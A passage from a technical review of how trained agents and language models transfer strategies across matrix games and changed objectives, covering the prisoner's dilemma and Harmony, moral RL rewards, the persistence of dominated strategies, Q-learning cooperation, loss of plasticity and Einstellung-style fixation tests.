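| Biased → uniform | 0.866 (24) | 0.855 (62) | 0.852 (67) | 0.833 (97) | 0.913 |
| Biased → another biased target | 0.856 (48) | 0.851 (84) | 0.866 (52) | 0.866 (50) | 0.927 |

Agents trained on the uniform target scored between 0.855 and 0.862 on it, and agents trained on the biased target did almost as well. But the agents trained on the uniform target did badly on the biased one. According to Silva and colleagues, this is because training on the uniform target favours small changes to the current quiz, while training on a biased target also teaches the agent to make large jumps, which it can use to search for other targets.

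Some of the difference probably comes from how hard each target is to match. In a second question bank, on medicine, 3,860 quizzes came close to the uniform target and only 86 to the biased one, so an agent is much more likely to find a good match for the uniform target by luck. The success with another biased target suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, but that target had a closer match available than the first one did. To separate the two causes, the researchers would need to report results for agents both trained and tested on the first biased target.

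The agents also lacked the information that either remedy would provide. In Silva and colleagues' setup, the agent's input describes the current quiz but not the target, so an agent given a new target cannot aim for it and can only search as it did before. Adding the target to the input would make the agent goal-conditioned. Successor features would also be an option, because the researchers use cosine similarity to measure how well a quiz matches the target, and this is a weighted sum of the quiz's proportions once they have been scaled to unit length. The target supplies the weights, so changing the target would only change w.

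## Language models trained on one matrix game and tested on others

In a matrix game, each player chooses one action and a table gives the payoffs for every combination of choices. Changing the payoffs changes what the players should do but not the format of the task, so matrix games are convenient for testing whether a strategy carries over to a new objective. Caiata and colleagues trained 49 small language models on 15 such games, one game at a time, and tested every trained model on all 15.

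### Nash equilibrium

Many of these games have no dominant strategy, so the researchers instead used the Nash equilibrium as their standard of good play. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing strategy alone. For two players with expected payoffs u₁ and u₂, strategies π₁ and π₂ form an equilibrium if u₁(π₁, π₂) ≥ u₁(s, π₂) and u₂(π₁, π₂) ≥ u₂(π₁, s) for every alternative s. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, because cooperating is strictly dominated and so is never a best reply.

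An equilibrium is pure if each player always takes the same action, and mixed if at least one of them randomises. The game of Chicken has both kinds. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Suppose they get 2 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does, while a driver who swerves alone gets 1 and the other gets 4. In each pure equilibrium, one driver swerves and the other drives on. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 1/3. Against such a driver, swerving earns 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3 on average, and driving on earns 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, so neither driver gains by changing.

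When a game had several equilibria, Caiata and colleagues took the mixed one as the target. In Pure Coordination, for example, both players earn more if they make the same choice. The target is to choose between the two actions at random with equal probability, although two players who do this will fail to match half the time. Nine of the 15 games have mixed targets, and the other six have a single action as the target.

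### How the models trained and what the score measures

The models had at most 3 billion parameters and came from families such as GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each game, using 20,000 examples for five epochs. Each prompt described the payoffs without naming the game. The example answer was a single letter standing for an action, which the researchers drew at random using the equilibrium probabilities. In the Chicken game above, a third of the answers would be the letter for swerving. The letters and their order changed from one example to the next.

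In the tests, the researchers compared the probability a model gave each letter with the equilibrium probability and took the mean squared difference as its error. For a game with two actions, the error is (q − p)², where q is the model's probability for one action and p is the equilibrium probability for the same action. With e₀ for the base model's error and e₁ for the error after training, the logarithmic score mentioned earlier is:

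log[(e₀ + c) / (e₁ + c)], with c ≈ 0.003

A fall in error from 0.25 to 0.05 gives a score of about 1.56, and a rise from 0.25 to 0.50 gives about −0.69.

Each of 15 copies of a model was trained on a different matrix game and then tested on all 15. Of the 225 results, 210 measure transfer to a game the copy wasn't trained on. Each result is an average over 2,000 trials, but it comes from a single training run.

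### The most and least useful games

Chicken, Entry Game and Pure Coordination were the best games to train on, and training on any of them improved average play across the target games. In Entry Game, two firms decide whether to enter a market that is too small for both. The least useful training games were Harmony, Trust Game and Bertrand Duopoly, a game of price competition with three actions. The paper shows these averages as colours in a grid, without numbers or confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell how large or reliable the differences are.

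The three best sources all have mixed targets, while the three weakest have pure ones. The reason may have little to do with strategy. Because the letters are random, a base model that strongly favours one of the two regardless of the payoffs will be right half the time in a game with a pure target. Its average error will be 0.5. A model that gives each letter a probability of one half has an error of 0.25 in the same game. An even split lowers the average error by the same 0.25 in every two-action game, whatever the target. A model trained on Pure Coordination learns to split the probability evenly, since the target there is always one half. It could therefore improve on most other games after learning only to be less confident.

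The explanation assumes that the base models strongly preferred particular letters. Their errors before training could confirm this. Comparing each trained model with a program that always splits its probability evenly would show how much of the improvement depended on the payoffs.

Caiata and colleagues tried to predict transfer from two features of each game. One is the entropy of the equilibrium strategy, which is 0 for a pure strategy and 1 for an even split. The other is how far a player's best reply depends on what the opponent does, which is 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always best, and 1 in Pure Coordination. When the researchers left one game out of the fitting and predicted its transfer scores, the two features reduced the squared error by 0.360 compared with a predictor based only on the games' names (95% confidence interval 0.180 to 0.520). This baseline is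 easy to beat because a name gives no information about a game that was left out of the fitting, but predictors based on raw payoffs and on several published descriptions of games did not beat it. The researchers also used performance on this test to choose a setting of their regression, which may make the result slightly too favourable.

Each feature worked on its own. That fits the idea that training mainly taught the models how confident to be, because the first feature measures how far the target is from a single certain answer.

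The pair of games accounted for 77.1% of the variance in transfer scores (interval 64.3% to 86.3%), while the choice of model accounted for 2.8% (0.9% to 8.1%). Caiata and colleagues attribute 63.5% of the games' share to the particular combination of source and target, rather than to some sources being generally useful or some targets generally easy. But the interval for that figure is 18.3% to 72.5%, so the combination may matter much less than they suggest.

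### Harmony and the prisoner's dilemma

Defection is the dominant action in the prisoner's dilemma, Deadlock and Compromise, and training on any one of them improved play in the other two. These gains were among the largest between any two games. In Harmony, the dominant action is cooperation, and Caiata and colleagues found no meaningful transfer in either direction between it and the other three games.

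The table shows a prisoner's dilemma and a game of Harmony that fit the researchers' definitions. This report uses its own numbers to make the games easy to compare.

| Model's action | Other player's action | Prisoner's dilemma: model, other | Harmony: model, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 | 1, 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5, 0 | 3, 1 |
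| Defect | Defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In both the prisoner's dilemma and Harmony, the dominant action earns the model 5 if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other player defects, while the alternative earns 3 or 0. Finding a dominant action requires only one's own payoffs, so a model that had learned to do this in the prisoner's dilemma would play Harmony just as well. If the base model's error was 0.25 and training brought it close to 0, the transfer score would be about 4.4. The absence of transfer is strong evidence that most of the models did not learn a general method for finding the dominant action. They also do not seem to have learned the cruder rule of picking the action with the highest possible payoff, which also gives the right answer in all four games.

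Caiata and colleagues suggest that the models learned to commit to self-interest in three of the games and to cooperation in Harmony. This is a little misleading, because a purely self-interested player also cooperates in Harmony. The models saw only random letters as names for the actions, so they would have had to recognise defection from the payoffs. They could do this by comparing what the players earn when they choose differently, and picking the action of whoever earns more. That action is defection in all four games, which is right in the prisoner's dilemma, Deadlock and Compromise but wrong in Harmony.

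This rule doesn't fully fit the result either. A model that confidently defected in Harmony would have an error of 1 and a transfer score of about −1.4, which would mean training had clearly harmed its performance. A score near zero falls between the two predictions. The grid averages over 49 models, and with these numbers the average would be zero if about a quarter of the models found the dominant action perfectly and the rest always defected. Most models may instead have become unsure when the payoffs looked unfamiliar. The scores of individual models on this pair of games would help distinguish these explanations.

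A more direct test would use different letters for the two players' actions. An experimenter could then turn the prisoner's dilemma into Harmony by changing only the other player's payoffs. A model that looks for its own dominant action would give the same answer in both games, while a model that has learned to get a higher payoff than the other player would change its answer.

*Feature-Based Choice and Similarity Perception in Normal-Form Games* (2013) reports an experiment in which changing certain features of the payoffs changed how people played, even though the equilibria stayed the same. The proposed explanation is that people simplify an unfamiliar game by ignoring the other player's incentives or by looking at only a few outcomes that stand out.

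An experiment on a language model's internal activity provides some evidence on whether there is a general tendency to cooperate that training could strengthen or weaken. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding varying amounts of one fixed pattern to that activity. Larger amounts made the model cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma. In Stag Hunt, where hunting a stag pays best if both players do it but hunting a hare is safer, larger amounts moved the model towards the hare, the less cooperative choice. The pattern had little graded effect in Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes, and none in Matching Pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The games evidently share some internal machinery, but adding this pattern does not consistently make the model more cooperative.

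### Changing the reward in the prisoner's dilemma

The models in the 15-game study learned by copying answers. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) instead used RL and gave different agents different objectives in the same game. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, on an iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same players meet repeatedly. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 4 and the other got 0. The prompt gave the payoff table and both players' previous moves, and called the actions "action1" and "action2". In the main experiments, the opponent was tit-for-tat, a program that repeats the agent's last move.

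The selfish reward was the agent's own payoff, and the utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward, so called because it enforces a rule regardless of the payoffs, was −3 when the agent defected against an opponent who had just cooperated and 0 otherwise. The researchers also tested a combination of the selfish and deontological rewards. They always prompted agents to get the highest possible score in points, so agents could learn about a moral objective only from the rewards.

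After 1,000 training episodes, the selfish agents defected almost all the time. Defecting is the equilibrium of a single round but a poor reply to tit-for-tat. If an agent cooperated in the previous round, it earns 15 points over the next five rounds by always cooperating and 8 by always defecting. These agents seem to have learned to maximise the payoff of each round separately. The utilitarian agents learned to cooperate. The deontological agents almost never defected against a cooperator, and they also came to prefer cooperation in general, although their reward did not require it after the opponent had defected.

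Tennant and colleagues then trained some agents on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and on one of the moral rewards for another 500. Under the utilitarian reward, defection becomes a dominated strategy, as in the example with sum-scoring. The agents partly unlearned their defection, but by the end of training they still cooperated less than agents trained only on the moral reward. In later tests the two groups played similarly. The agents trained only on the moral reward had trained on it for twice as long, so their higher cooperation does not show that selfish training reduced the other group's cooperation. The fair comparison is with agents trained on the moral reward alone for 500 episodes.

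### The trained agents in other games

Tennant and colleagues tested the agents on four more games against an opponent that chose at random. They renamed the actions "action3" for cooperation and "action4" for defection. The deontological agents still avoided defecting against cooperators, and they mostly defected after the opponent had defected. The agents had therefore learned a rule based on the opponent's last move, and it carried over to the new games. The rule did not depend on the payoffs, so changing them was unlikely to break it.

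The utilitarian agents cooperated almost regardless of the game. To see when that is a mistake, compare the average total payoff of the two players when the agent always cooperates or always defects against a random opponent:

| Game | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (training game) | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
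| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 |

Defective Coordination, where mutual defection earns each player 4 and mutual cooperation earns 1, is the only game in the set where always cooperating does worse. It is therefore the only one that can distinguish an agent that maximises the total payoff from one that has simply learned to cooperate. The utilitarian agents did especially badly there. Tennant and colleagues' explanation is that training on a game where cooperation is best produced a bias towards cooperation whatever the objective. In this respect, the result resembles the failure to transfer between the prisoner's dilemma and Harmony.

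Even the successful transfer may depend partly on the prompt format. Cooperation was the lower-numbered action in both training and testing, and normally came first in the table. When the researchers reversed both the rows and the columns, the selfish agents chose cooperation as often as they had chosen defection before, apparently because cooperation was now where defection had been in the table. Swapping the meanings of action1 and action2 had a similar effect and made the selfish agents look moral. Most agents coped with changes to only the rows or only the columns, and with payoffs written out as sentences. When a prompt gave no payoffs, their choices became closer to random.

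Another problem is that every printed test prompt describes a previous round in which the model defected, its opponent cooperated, and they earned 4 and 0 points respectively. Those payoffs match the prisoner's dilemma but contradict the payoff table in each of the other four games. If the researchers used the prompts as printed, the new games may have looked more like the prisoner's dilemma than they should have.

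The original model is a poor baseline because it often failed to give one of the permitted answers, even when told to follow a moral value. The experiment therefore can't show whether instructions would have worked as well as training. *MoralReason* (2025) objects more broadly that the long training and the similarity between the training and test games make it hard to prove that the agents' morality generalises.

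Other tests differ more from the training game. *LLMs as Machini Moralis* took models fine-tuned to make selfish or moral choices and tested them on dilemmas involving self-driving cars and on setting prices in a competitive market. The fine-tuning made the models behave more like the intended type of agent.

### Larger models and longer games

All the models in the 15-game study were small, and larger ones may play differently before they are trained on a game. In one comparison from *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, a model with 8 billion parameters cooperated in 2% of prisoner's dilemmas, while three models with 32 to 72 billion cooperated in all of them. Training the larger models to defect would mean overcoming a strong tendency to cooperate, so it could affect their play in other games differently.

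The games of Caiata and colleagues also lasted only one round, so the models never had to consider how an opponent would respond later. The equilibrium strategy does not always earn the most. In Chicken, against an opponent who always swerves, driving on earns 4, while the equilibrium strategy earns 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 4, or about 3.3, so a model could improve its play against real opponents and get a worse score.

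Learning by imitation may also have encouraged shortcuts. In the prisoner's dilemma, every example answer was the letter for defection, without an explanation, so any rule that produced the right letter was good enough. A model that answered with a single letter also could not compare the payoffs in writing first. Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, trained the reasoning more directly. They prompted Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, to think before acting, and rewarded correct answers to questions about what the other player would earn or how to respond to a particular action. A model that had practised working out its best response to each action in the prisoner's dilemma would have a better chance of recognising that it should cooperate in Harmony.

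## Why a learner can keep a dominated strategy

When Tennant and colleagues switched agents from a selfish reward to the sum of both players' payoffs, defection became a dominated strategy, but 500 more episodes of training only partly removed it. An agent can keep such a strategy for a long time or forever, even though a better action is available at every step. Simple versions of three common learning methods show how this happens.

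### Learning values without exploring

Suppose an agent has two actions. The old one always earns 1 and the new one always earns 2, whatever anyone else does, so the old action is strictly dominated. The agent keeps an estimate of what each action earns and, as in Q-learning, updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

The learning rate is 0.1. The estimate for the old action is 1, which is correct. The new action's true value is 2, but its estimate is 0, perhaps because it earned no reward under the previous objective. One trial of the new action raises its estimate to 0.2, and a second raises it to 0.38. After n trials the estimate is 2(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is 0.94 for six trials and 1.04 for seven, so seven trials are enough to reverse the ranking.

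An agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate never makes those trials. It keeps earning 1 from the old action, whose estimate is already right, while its wrong estimate of the new action stays at 0. If the agent tries the new action 1% of the time, seven trials take about 700 steps on average. A learning rate of 0.5 would reduce this to two trials, or about 200 steps, but would not help an agent that never explores.

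The starting estimate matters too. If the estimate for the new action had started at 3, the agent would have tried that action at once, and the estimate would have fallen towards 2 without dropping below 1. Many programs also explore less as training goes on. If the objective changes after exploration has stopped, a wrong estimate can stay wrong permanently.

### Policy gradients and rare actions

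Let p be the probability that a policy-gradient agent takes the better of two actions, and let Δ be the difference between their payoffs. In the simplest case, training adjusts a single number θ, and a sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

A small increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so it raises the expected payoff by p(1 − p)Δ times as much. Policy-gradient training changes θ at that rate, which means that p grows at the rate:

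dp/dt = p(1 − p) × p(1 − p)Δ = p²(1 − p)²Δ

When p is small, this is roughly p²Δ, so an agent that takes the better action a tenth as often improves about a hundred times more slowly. One factor of p comes from the agent rarely taking the action and so rarely receiving its reward. The other comes from the sigmoid being nearly flat at its ends, where a change in θ barely affects p.

Integrating this equation gives the time needed to get from a starting probability p₀ to 0.5:

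T = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / Δ

| Starting probability of the better action | Time to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 13/Δ |
| 0.01 | about 108/Δ |
| 0.001 | about 1,013/Δ |

With a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is about 100 updates. Unlike a value learner that never explores, the agent eventually switches to the better action, but success on the old task slows the change. If the old action had an equally large advantage under the old objective, raising p from 0.001 back to 0.5 takes as long as lowering it did.

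Language models have billions of adjustable weights, so these times don't apply to them directly, but something similar seems to happen. Developers often apply SFT to a model before RL. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *When RL Fails after SFT* that models with too much SFT often improve little during RL. These models tended to be over-confident, giving very high probabilities to particular next words or word fragments. Small changes to their weights also had large effects, which the one-parameter example does not include. Liu and colleagues' remedy, Rejuvenation, improved later RL on mathematics and agent tasks.

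### Copying other learners

Learners can also copy one another. In a standard model, each member of a large population occasionally meets another at random and may adopt that member's strategy, with a probability that depends on the strategies' payoffs. Under the best-known rule, the replicator dynamics, the share p of the better of two strategies grows at the rate p(1 − p)Δ, where Δ is the difference in payoff. Reaching a share of 0.5 takes only about 2.2/Δ from 0.1, 4.6/Δ from 0.01 and 6.9/Δ from 0.001. Game theorists have proved that any strategy strictly dominated by another single strategy dies out under a broad class of such rules.

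Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies Under Imitation Dynamics*, showed that this result depends on how learners choose whom to copy. A strictly dominated strategy can survive if learners favour rare strategies, or if they favour common ones.

In one example, learners look for someone who uses a different strategy, and they try a second time if the first person they meet uses the same one. Suppose the better strategy yields 10 and the worse one 8, and a third of the population uses the worse one. Suppose also that learners considering the better strategy always adopt it, while those considering the worse one adopt it 80% of the time. A user of the better strategy has a 5/9 chance of finding a user of the worse one in two attempts, so the share of the population ready to switch to the worse strategy is 2/3 × 5/9 × 0.8, or about 0.30. A user of the worse strategy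 has an 8/9 chance of finding a user of the better one, so the share ready to switch the other way is 1/3 × 8/9 × 1, also about 0.30. Because these shares are equal, a third of the population continues to use the worse strategy.

Users of the common strategy usually meet one another first, so a second attempt gives them the most extra chances to switch. This offsets the rare strategy's lower payoff. With m attempts, the worse strategy survives if its payoff is more than 1/m of the better strategy's, or more than half with two attempts.

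Other rules favour common strategies. Suppose each learner instead meets three others and considers whatever most of them are doing. With the same payoffs of 10 and 8, the worse strategy takes over completely if more than about 61% of the population starts with it, and disappears if the starting share is lower. Mertikopoulos and Viossat note earlier work in which a tendency to conform sustained cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

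Learners in these examples never compare a strategy's payoff with their own, so they sometimes switch to something worse. If they copy only strategies that currently earn more than their own, a dominated strategy can't survive in a two-strategy game, but it can survive in larger games if conditions keep changing. In one simulation, an opponent alternates between two moves. Strategy A earns 1 against the first move and 0 against the second, B does the reverse, and C always earns slightly less than B. Whenever the opponent plays the second move, users of A gain by switching to either B or C, so C keeps gaining users. With a copying rule that favours rare strategies, C kept an average share of about 20% when it earned 0.05 less than B, and about 10% when it earned 0.1 less.

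These results are proofs and simulations for very large populations, not observations of people or machines. The general theorem covers only sufficiently small payoff differences, although the example with payoffs of 10 and 8 shows that a dominated strategy can survive larger differences under some rules.

### Kinds of exposure

A learner may simply have a better strategy available, or may see others use it, be given a description of it, or try it and collect the reward. How much each kind of exposure helps depends on how the learner learns.

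| Exposure to the better strategy | Value learner that never explores | Policy-gradient agent that rarely takes it | Learners that copy others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | No effect | Enough in principle, but slow | No effect if nobody uses it |
| Seen in others | Helps if the agent can train on others' actions and rewards | Helps if the agent also trains to copy them | Necessary, but may not be enough |
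| Described | Helps if it changes the estimate | Helps if it raises the probability | Helps if someone then starts using it |
| Tried and rewarded | Enough after several trials | Helps, but may take many trials | May not last, because learners can switch back |

A few demonstrations could greatly shorten a policy-gradient agent's training. If copying them raised p from 0.001 to 0.1, reaching 0.5 would then take 13/Δ instead of 1,013/Δ. A description of the better strategy is harder for simple agents to use. An ordinary Q-learner has no input for one, so somebody would have to turn it into a new starting estimate. A language model can read a description in its prompt but may not act on it.

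Even perfectly rational learners can lack the experience they need to discover how others would play. Clark, Fudenberg and He (2022), in *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models*, analyse learners who update their beliefs correctly and plan ahead. In one of their games, three players choose in turn whether to drop out or pass. If the first player usually drops out, the second rarely gets a turn and has little reason to experiment, so second players may never discover that third players would pass. Dropping out can then persist. If the payoffs stay the same but all three choose at once and see one another's choices afterwards, the only outcome that lasts is for everyone to pass.

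Taking a dominated action is not always a mistake, either. In another of their games, a player can stay out and earn 0, enter cautiously and lose 1, or enter fully and either earn 2 or lose 5, depending on how a second player responds. Staying out strictly dominates cautious entry, but the player learns nothing about the second player by staying out. Both kinds of entry provide the same information, and cautious entry has the smaller expected loss if the probability of the response that makes full entry lose 5 is above 3/7. A patient player may therefore enter cautiously for a while to find out whether full entry is worthwhile.

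### Q-learning programs and people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the cases so far, a better action exists whatever the other player does. Repeated games are less clear-cut. *Algorithmic Cooperation*, a discussion paper by Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), compared pairs of Q-learning programs with pairs of people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earned R (32, 40 or 48) if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other earned 12.

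As in the earlier prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation is strictly dominated in a single round but need not be when the game is repeated. After each round, the game continues with probability δ. If the other player uses grim trigger, cooperating until someone defects and then always defecting, then always cooperating earns R/(1 − δ) in expectation, while always defecting earns 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ). With R = 32, cooperating earns 128 and defecting earns 125 when δ = 0.75, but cooperating earns 64 and defecting earns 75 when δ = 0.5. Of the study's 12 combinations of R and δ, only R = 32 with δ = 0.5 ruled out cooperation as part of an equilibrium. A program that defects in the other 11 may be missing a better joint outcome, but it is not necessarily using a dominated strategy.

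Each program remembered only the previous round. It kept eight estimates, one for each of two actions in four situations: both players had cooperated, both had defected, or only one or the other had defected. It updated them with a learning rate α of 0.15:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[payoff + δ × highest Q in the next situation]

In the standard setting, exploration decreased at a rate that gave each estimate about 20 random tests. Training ended when neither program had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. The researchers then stopped the learning and recorded 1,000 more rounds. They ran this procedure with 1,000 pairs of programs for each combination.

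Kasberger and colleagues recruited 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam for the four combinations with R of at least 40 and δ of at least 0.9. Participants played up to 15 games, changing partners between games within groups of ten. Data for the other eight combinations came from earlier experiments. The table shows cooperation rates, as percentages, in the order people / standard programs / programs with about 1,000 random tests of each estimate.

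| Chance of another round (δ) | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 21 / 0 / 0 | 45 / 3 / 0 |
| 0.75 | 19 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 0 / 0 | 68 / 31 / 27 |
| 0.90 | 36 / 9 / 0 | 80 / 39 / 20 | 89 / 66 / 81 |
| 0.95 | 52 / 38 / 8 | 83 / 55 / 85 | 88 / 60 / 91 |

People cooperated more than the standard programs in all 12 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The 41-point gap at R = 40 and δ = 0.9 was not significant, probably because the programs' results varied greatly from pair to pair and the data for people came from only six groups.

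More exploration raised cooperation when R and δ were both high, in two cases to slightly above the human level, but lowered it in several others. A program that tries cooperating with a defector earns 12 instead of 25, so the trial confirms that defecting is better. Cooperating earns more only if the other program switches too. With R = 32 and δ = 0.95, 92% of the programs with the most exploration always defected, even though a cooperative equilibrium existed.

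Outdated estimates did matter for one unusual strategy, which Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift. It cooperates only after both players have defected, so two programs that use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With R = 48 and δ = 0.95, 64% of the standard programs learned it. Any of them could have earned 50 instead of 48 by defecting when its partner was about to cooperate, and the partner would have defected in the next round anyway.

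Kasberger and colleagues attribute this to the estimate for the situation after such a defection, which can be too low. That situation rarely occurs once the alternation is established, so its estimate may still reflect an earlier period when both programs defected all the time. Under the update rule, cooperation looks better if the estimate is too low by more than (50 − R)/δ, which at δ = 0.95 is about 2 for R = 48, 11 for R = 40 and 19 for R = 32. The correct value at R = 48 is about 724, so an error of 0.3% is enough. This may be why the strategy was so common at R = 48 but accounted for only 9% of programs at R = 40 and 2% at R = 32. When the researchers kept exploration at 5% or more, fewer programs used the strategy, but it didn't disappear.

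Asker and co-authors studied Q-learners in a pricing game, and Kasberger and colleagues summarise the results. Q-learners that also updated their estimates for actions they had not taken quickly reached the one-round equilibrium, while those that updated only the action taken kept prices higher. Studies have also found that Q-learners with no memory can learn to cooperate, even though mutual defection is then the only equilibrium. In that case, keeping a dominated action leaves both players better off.

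In the four new combinations, 83% to 95% of people used the cooperative strategies grim trigger or tit-for-tat, or a close relative of one of them. The standard programs also used tit-for-tat, but hardly ever grim trigger. They more often learned win-shift-lose-shift or win-stay-lose-shift. Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the previous round.

These differences depend partly on whether players change partners. People did, while the programs normally kept the same partner throughout training. When the researchers rematched programs in groups of ten, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation also fell below 10% except where δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40, so changing partners does not explain why people cooperated more.

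Another difference is that people read instructions before their first choice and brought a lifetime of experience with cooperation, while the programs started from scratch and learned the payoffs only by acting. The human figures include the games in which people were still learning, but the programs' figures come only from play after training. The experiment therefore compares what people and programs ended up doing and doesn't measure how well either could give up an old strategy.

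### Networks that lose the ability to learn

All three simple learners can still respond to a reward when they receive one. A neural network can lose some of this ability, which researchers call loss of plasticity. It may then learn a new task more slowly than an untrained network would, even if nothing specific to the old task interferes.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that early training can cause lasting damage. They trained an actor-critic agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After the agent collected 100 observations, they updated its networks 100,000 times on those observations alone, then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after nearly a million new observations.

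A second experiment tested whether such an agent fails because its experience is poor. An agent that made nine updates per step performed badly. A new agent with fresh networks was given the first agent's stored experience and quickly approached the best possible performance. The first agent therefore had the experience it needed but could not learn from it.

To fix this, they periodically reset some or all of an agent's network layers while keeping the stored experience. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised the average score of one type of agent from 501 to 656 and of another from 569 to 762. The resets worked badly when the researchers also deleted the stored experience. After a change of objective, though, the stored rewards would be out of date, so they would help only if someone recalculated them.

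Dohare and colleagues (2024) studied longer sequences of changing tasks. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports that Dohare and colleagues' experiments, based on images of handwritten digits, found that networks tend to lose plasticity after extended training on changing data, and that smaller networks lose it sooner.

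Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight languages, and measured how quickly it learned. The ability to learn Vietnamese began to decline after the first cycle in models with 5 and 12 million parameters, but only after the seventh in a model with 83 million.

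Training on other languages helped at first, especially in the larger models, but every model eventually began to get worse. The number of cycles before this happened grew more slowly than model size, so making models larger delays the problem with diminishing returns. Even the largest model was small by current standards, so it is uncertain how far this trend continues.

How abruptly tasks change may also matter. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that earlier experiments switched tasks abruptly, and reports that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when tasks change gradually. A trainer could blend the old task into the new one, but that may not prevent the loss entirely, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found it in models trained on a constant mixture of languages.

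Pretraining choices can also affect a model's plasticity. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied the strength of weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. Models pretrained with stronger weight decay gained more from later fine-tuning. Some base models that did worse after pretraining did better after fine-tuning, so the base model with the best score may not be the one that adapts best.

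## Language agents that persist with a method that has stopped working

If a tool or method stops working during a task, a language-model agent with fixed weights can respond only to what it reads in its context. Recent tests of how well agents respond to such changes borrow from older experiments on people, who also tend to persist with a familiar method.

### Water jars and card sorting

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins described experiments in which people measured out water with three jars. Suppose jar A holds 21 units, jar B 127 and jar C 3, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, since 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. After several problems with the same solution, people were given jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18. The practised method works, because 39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18, but so does 15 + 3. Most people who had practised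 the long method used it again, while nearly everyone in a control group that had not practised it used the short one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a setting or attitude.

Both methods give the right amount, so the long one is worse only if effort counts. A later problem had jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6. The long method gives 9, which is wrong, while the short method, 14 − 8, gives 6. In school classes working without time pressure, pupils kept using the long method on 70% of the problems that both methods solve, and 58% of pupils failed the problem that only the short method solves. When experimenters told pupils that the test was timed and would affect their grades, these rates rose to 98% and 97%. A written warning, "Don't be blind", led more than half of those who received it to use the simplest solution afterwards.

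Adults who know that they should look for the shortest solution also persist with a longer method they have learned. In *Mind the Trap*, Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012) gave students a maze version of the task before testing whether meditation training reduced rigidity. After practice, the students attempted six problems. Four had both a long and a short route, and two had only the short one. Students scored a point for each problem on which they used the long route, or took more than a minute when only the short one worked. Two groups of 32 averaged 2.78 and 3.50 points out of 6. These averages exclude people who had not learned the long route properly.

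People remain influenced by an old solution even when they are looking for another. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* cites recordings of people thinking aloud during the jar task, in which they kept starting with the wrong element.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, from the 1940s, a person sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning, so the old method fails. Continuing to sort by the old rule is a perseverative error, which psychologists distinguish from losing track of a rule that still applies.

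*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023), an early study of the Einstellung effect in language models, used quiz-show puzzles in which contestants sort 16 words into four groups despite misleading clues. GPT-4 did much worse than expert human players. However, the clues were distractions within each puzzle, not methods that had worked before, so the study did not test a practised habit.

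### Tools that stop working without warning

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted the card test to agents that use tools. These agents run inside a harness, a program that gives the model its context, carries out its tool calls and records the results. In the main experiment, the agent handled 90 requests to arrange meetings. It had 15 tools for finding a free time, in three groups of five, and the tools differed only in their names and descriptions. At any moment, one group worked and the other two returned a bare failure message.

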